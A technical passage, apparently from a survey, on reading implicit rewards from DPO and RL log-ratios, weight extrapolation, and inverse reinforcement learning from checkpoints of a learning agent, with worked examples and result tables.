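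The half-trained policy from the first section, which ranks B above A, has such a covariance. Doubling its log-ratios changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04 to 0.050, 0.946 and 0.003. Average reward rises from 0.78 to 0.81 because C becomes very unlikely, even though A, the best response, also becomes less likely. Multiplying the log-ratios by 10 reduces A's probability to below 1%. So a higher average reward after rescaling doesn't show that the log-ratio ranks the responses correctly.

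Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolated the weights instead, adding a multiple of the change that training made to them. Like weight averaging, this only approximately rescales the token log-ratios. Zheng and colleagues ran DPO on different shares of the UltraFeedback preference data and chose the multiple with a separate reward model. The table shows win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length.

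| Share of the data | After DPO | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data beat the fully trained one. By this measure, its direction was therefore already good enough, and it mostly lacked scale. The model trained on 40% gained the least. Even a small extrapolation made its answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng and colleagues suspect this model had learned to favour length, since preferred answers in the data average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. More training had apparently made the direction worse, though this result comes from a single run.

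They also extrapolated twelve released models, and all improved on the same benchmark, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. But extrapolating from a base model through its supervised version made the result worse, and extrapolating between two separately trained versions of Gemma didn't help. These failures are another warning against using the wrong reference when reading rewards from released checkpoints.

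In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) later doubled the log-ratios of four DPO models with the token-by-token method and found that the benefit varied by model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, before → after | Arena-Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% → 36.5% | 45.5% → 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% → 28.6% | 26.2% → 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% → 4.5% | 11.6% → 19.8% |
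| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% → 4.5% | 15.6% → 9.9% |

(The two small models have identical AlpacaEval scores after rescaling, even to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.)

They also rescaled the difference between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of it trained further on mathematics problems. For each factor, they trained a copy of the starting model to imitate the rescaled mixture, then tested the copy on the AIME 2024 competition.

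| Factor | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30.0% | 12,602 |
| 1 (DeepScaleR itself) | 37.5% | 8,520 |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 8,091 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 7,441 |
| 5 | 31.3% | 6,297 |
| 10 | 29.6% | 6,004 |

Answers kept getting shorter as the factor grew, while accuracy rose and then fell back to its starting level. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact peak is unreliable. But if the log-ratio had reflected only a reward for correct answers, exact rescaling would never have lowered accuracy. Either the log-ratio also strongly favoured short answers, or the token-by-token approximation and the imitation step introduced errors.

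### Using the path itself

Developers who save checkpoints during training have more to work with than the two endpoints. Rearranging the earlier formula for an ideal update from π_k to π_{k+1} gives

log [π_{k+1}(y|x) / π_k(y|x)] = η ( r(x, y) − β L_k ) + a constant for the prompt,

where η is the step size and L_k is the log-ratio of π_k to the reference. A single update therefore gives the exact reward gaps, however far the policy is from the optimum. For a single token, the change is η times its advantage under π_k, with the penalty included.

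Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, proposed inferring a reward by watching an agent while it learns. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is already close to optimal. Their observer instead sees a series of improving policies and assumes that each update is a soft policy improvement, meaning that

π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to exp( Q_k(s, a)/α ).

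Q_k is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its old policy. It includes a bonus for entropy with weight α. Solving for the reward gives

recovered reward = α log π_{k+1}(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}) at the next state ],

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The first term equals Q_k up to a number for each state. The second removes what the old policy would go on to earn after this action. The result can differ from the true reward only by a discounted version of the ambiguity that the first section described for single tokens, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

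In a small grid world where the observer knew two successive policies exactly, an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the maximum score of 5.68, though the learner's second policy had scored only 0.72. The observer did less well when it saw only 1,000 moves per update and used the wrong α. It scored 4.68 after watching a learner that made soft improvements and peaked at 4.18, and 3.65 after watching a Q-learning agent that reached 3.99. In three of four simulated robot tasks, where the learner used PPO, the observer ended up better than the last policy it had watched. In the fourth, Hopper, it ended up worse than the first policy it had watched.

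Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume ordinary gradient steps instead. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. Let G_k be a matrix whose columns show how the policy's average value of each feature changes with the network's weights θ. A gradient step then changes θ by η_k G_k ω, and the estimate is

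the ω that minimises  Σ_k ‖ θ_{k+1} − θ_k − η_k G_k ω ‖².

This is ordinary least squares. The observer estimates each G_k by sampling from the checkpoint. If the observer sees only behaviour, they first fit a policy to each batch, then estimate the step sizes and ω in turn.

For a language model, G_k already includes the effects of shared weights and of how rarely the policy produces some responses. The estimator could therefore remove the errors that make ordinary gradient steps rank responses wrongly, which rescaling cannot do. But it can recover only rewards that the chosen features can express. The theoretical error bound also grows with the number of weights in the policy, so it guarantees little for a network with billions of them.

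In a grid world with five kinds of area, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the reward weights from a single learning step when their gradient estimates were accurate. Their method also worked on three learners that didn't follow the policy gradient. The earlier method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner, whose updates are not soft improvements. On Hopper, Ramponi's method found a useful reward where Jacq's failed, but its task was easier. It had to weight only two features, distance moved and action size, while Jacq's had to learn a neural network.

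Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, extended the gradient approach to rewards represented by a neural network. They assumed the observer knows the learning rate and tested the method on simple motion-planning problems.

### One update, read correctly and incorrectly

Suppose the model in the running example is a table of logits, and training takes one ordinary gradient step of size 1 from the reference. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 to 0.0489, 0.6736 and 0.2776, so their log-probabilities change by −0.023, 0.116 and −0.232.

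The logit changes add up to zero, so subtracting the average of the three log-probability changes from each one gives the logit changes. Under the correct rule, each logit change is the response's old probability times its advantage, so dividing it by that probability gives the advantage.

| Response | True reward | Gradient step (correct) | Ideal update (wrong) | Soft improvement, α = 0.1 (wrong) |
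|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.47 | −0.023 | −0.302 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.116 | −0.040 |
| C | 0 | −0.53 | −0.232 | −0.128 |

The correct rule gives the true gaps of 0.2 and 0.8. Treating the step as an ideal update ranks B above A. Treating it as a soft improvement ranks even C above A, because using an entropy bonus amounts to assuming that every response was equally likely at the start. Conversely, if the step had been an ideal update and the observer had treated it as an ordinary gradient step, the estimated gap between A and B would have been 7.7 instead of 0.2.

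Even the correct rule is very sensitive to error for rare responses because it divides by their probability. An error of 0.01 in A's log-probability change would shift the gap between A and B by about 0.14. Dividing by a probability of 10⁻³¹, which is normal for a long answer, is unworkable, and any practical method would have to work with the network's weights.

Any correction must assume something about the update rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. They prove that an observer of such a learner can be guaranteed to find the best action, but not the rewards of the other actions. Suppose instead that the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's current estimated reward, and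 that these estimates converge to the true rewards. An observer who knows how strongly the learner's choices depend on its estimates can then recover the rewards from how often each action occurs.

### Why language models are harder

Nobody appears to have applied these learner-based methods to a language model. The closest published experiment is by Li and colleagues, who read token rewards from supervised fine-tuning by comparing the final model with an earlier checkpoint. The best baseline was a checkpoint about halfway through training. They suggest that earlier checkpoints are too weak for a useful comparison and later ones are too similar to the final model. In an ideal run, the choice of checkpoint would affect only the scale of the log-ratio, but supervised fine-tuning has no training reward to compare the result with.

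Real training runs also break the assumptions about updates. Developers usually save a checkpoint only after many steps, and clipping, GRPO's division by the standard deviation and AdamW's rescaling of gradients all change each update. On a table of logits, AdamW's first step would raise A and B by the same amount, so that step wouldn't reveal which had the higher reward. Someone with the optimiser's saved averages for every step could reconstruct the gradients, but outsiders almost never have those averages.

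### Regressing out length and formatting

A simpler correction, which needs no checkpoints, is to regress the log-ratio on token count and formatting across several responses to each prompt and keep the residual. This removes drift that grows linearly with length, but it also removes any reward the developers gave for length or for qualities that correlate with it.

Suppose a log-ratio is perfect: correct answers score exactly 4 higher than wrong ones, and length has no effect. Half the answers are correct. Correct answers average 300 tokens and wrong ones 100, with a standard deviation of 100 within each group. Regressing the log-ratio on length alone gives a slope of 0.01 per token. Subtracting this fitted length effect shrinks the average gap between correct and wrong answers from 4 to 2, and a correct answer that is 200 tokens longer than another correct one now scores 2 lower, though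 both should score the same.

Including correctness in the regression would fix this example, but it requires correctness labels. Subtracting only the excess effect of length requires scores from the training reward. Comparing only responses of similar length and formatting is safer and requires neither, but it doesn't show how the reward depended on length.

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

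A recovered reward can be wrong even if training the starting model on it reproduces the tuned model. Every policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, so training to the optimum on the rewards read from a half-trained policy gives back exactly that policy. The true reward would fail to reproduce the half-trained policy, because training to the optimum on it gives a different one.

Repeating the original training, including its early stop, is a fairer test because the true reward would pass, apart from random variation. Wrong rewards can still pass when the network can't distinguish some responses. In the earlier example where A and C have identical features, only their weighted average reward affects training. Rewards of 0 for A and 0.143 for C have the same weighted average as the true rewards of 1.0 and 0, so they would give the same policy at every step, even though they make A,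 the best response, the worst.

Comparing scores instead of policies is an even weaker test. Jacq and colleagues judged a recovered reward by how well an observer trained on it performed. By this standard, their method also succeeded with a learner that followed no update rule, whose policies they made by randomly mixing a uniform policy with the optimal one. The observer scored 3.95 on average, against 1.76 for the learner. A recovered reward can therefore produce good behaviour even if the observer's assumption about learning is false.

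Changing the setting makes the test harder to pass. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, with an entropy bonus, optimal behaviour in one environment is consistent with many rewards. Optimal behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

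One could test a reading from a language model by training from a different reference model. If the new reference makes A, B and C equally likely, training to the optimum on the half-trained policy's readings gives A a probability of 43%, while training on the true rewards gives it 88%. The gap would show that the readings are wrong, but measuring it requires a second model trained on the true rewards. Researchers can use this test to validate a correction method on rewards they already know, but an outsider with a single pair of checkpoints cannot run it.
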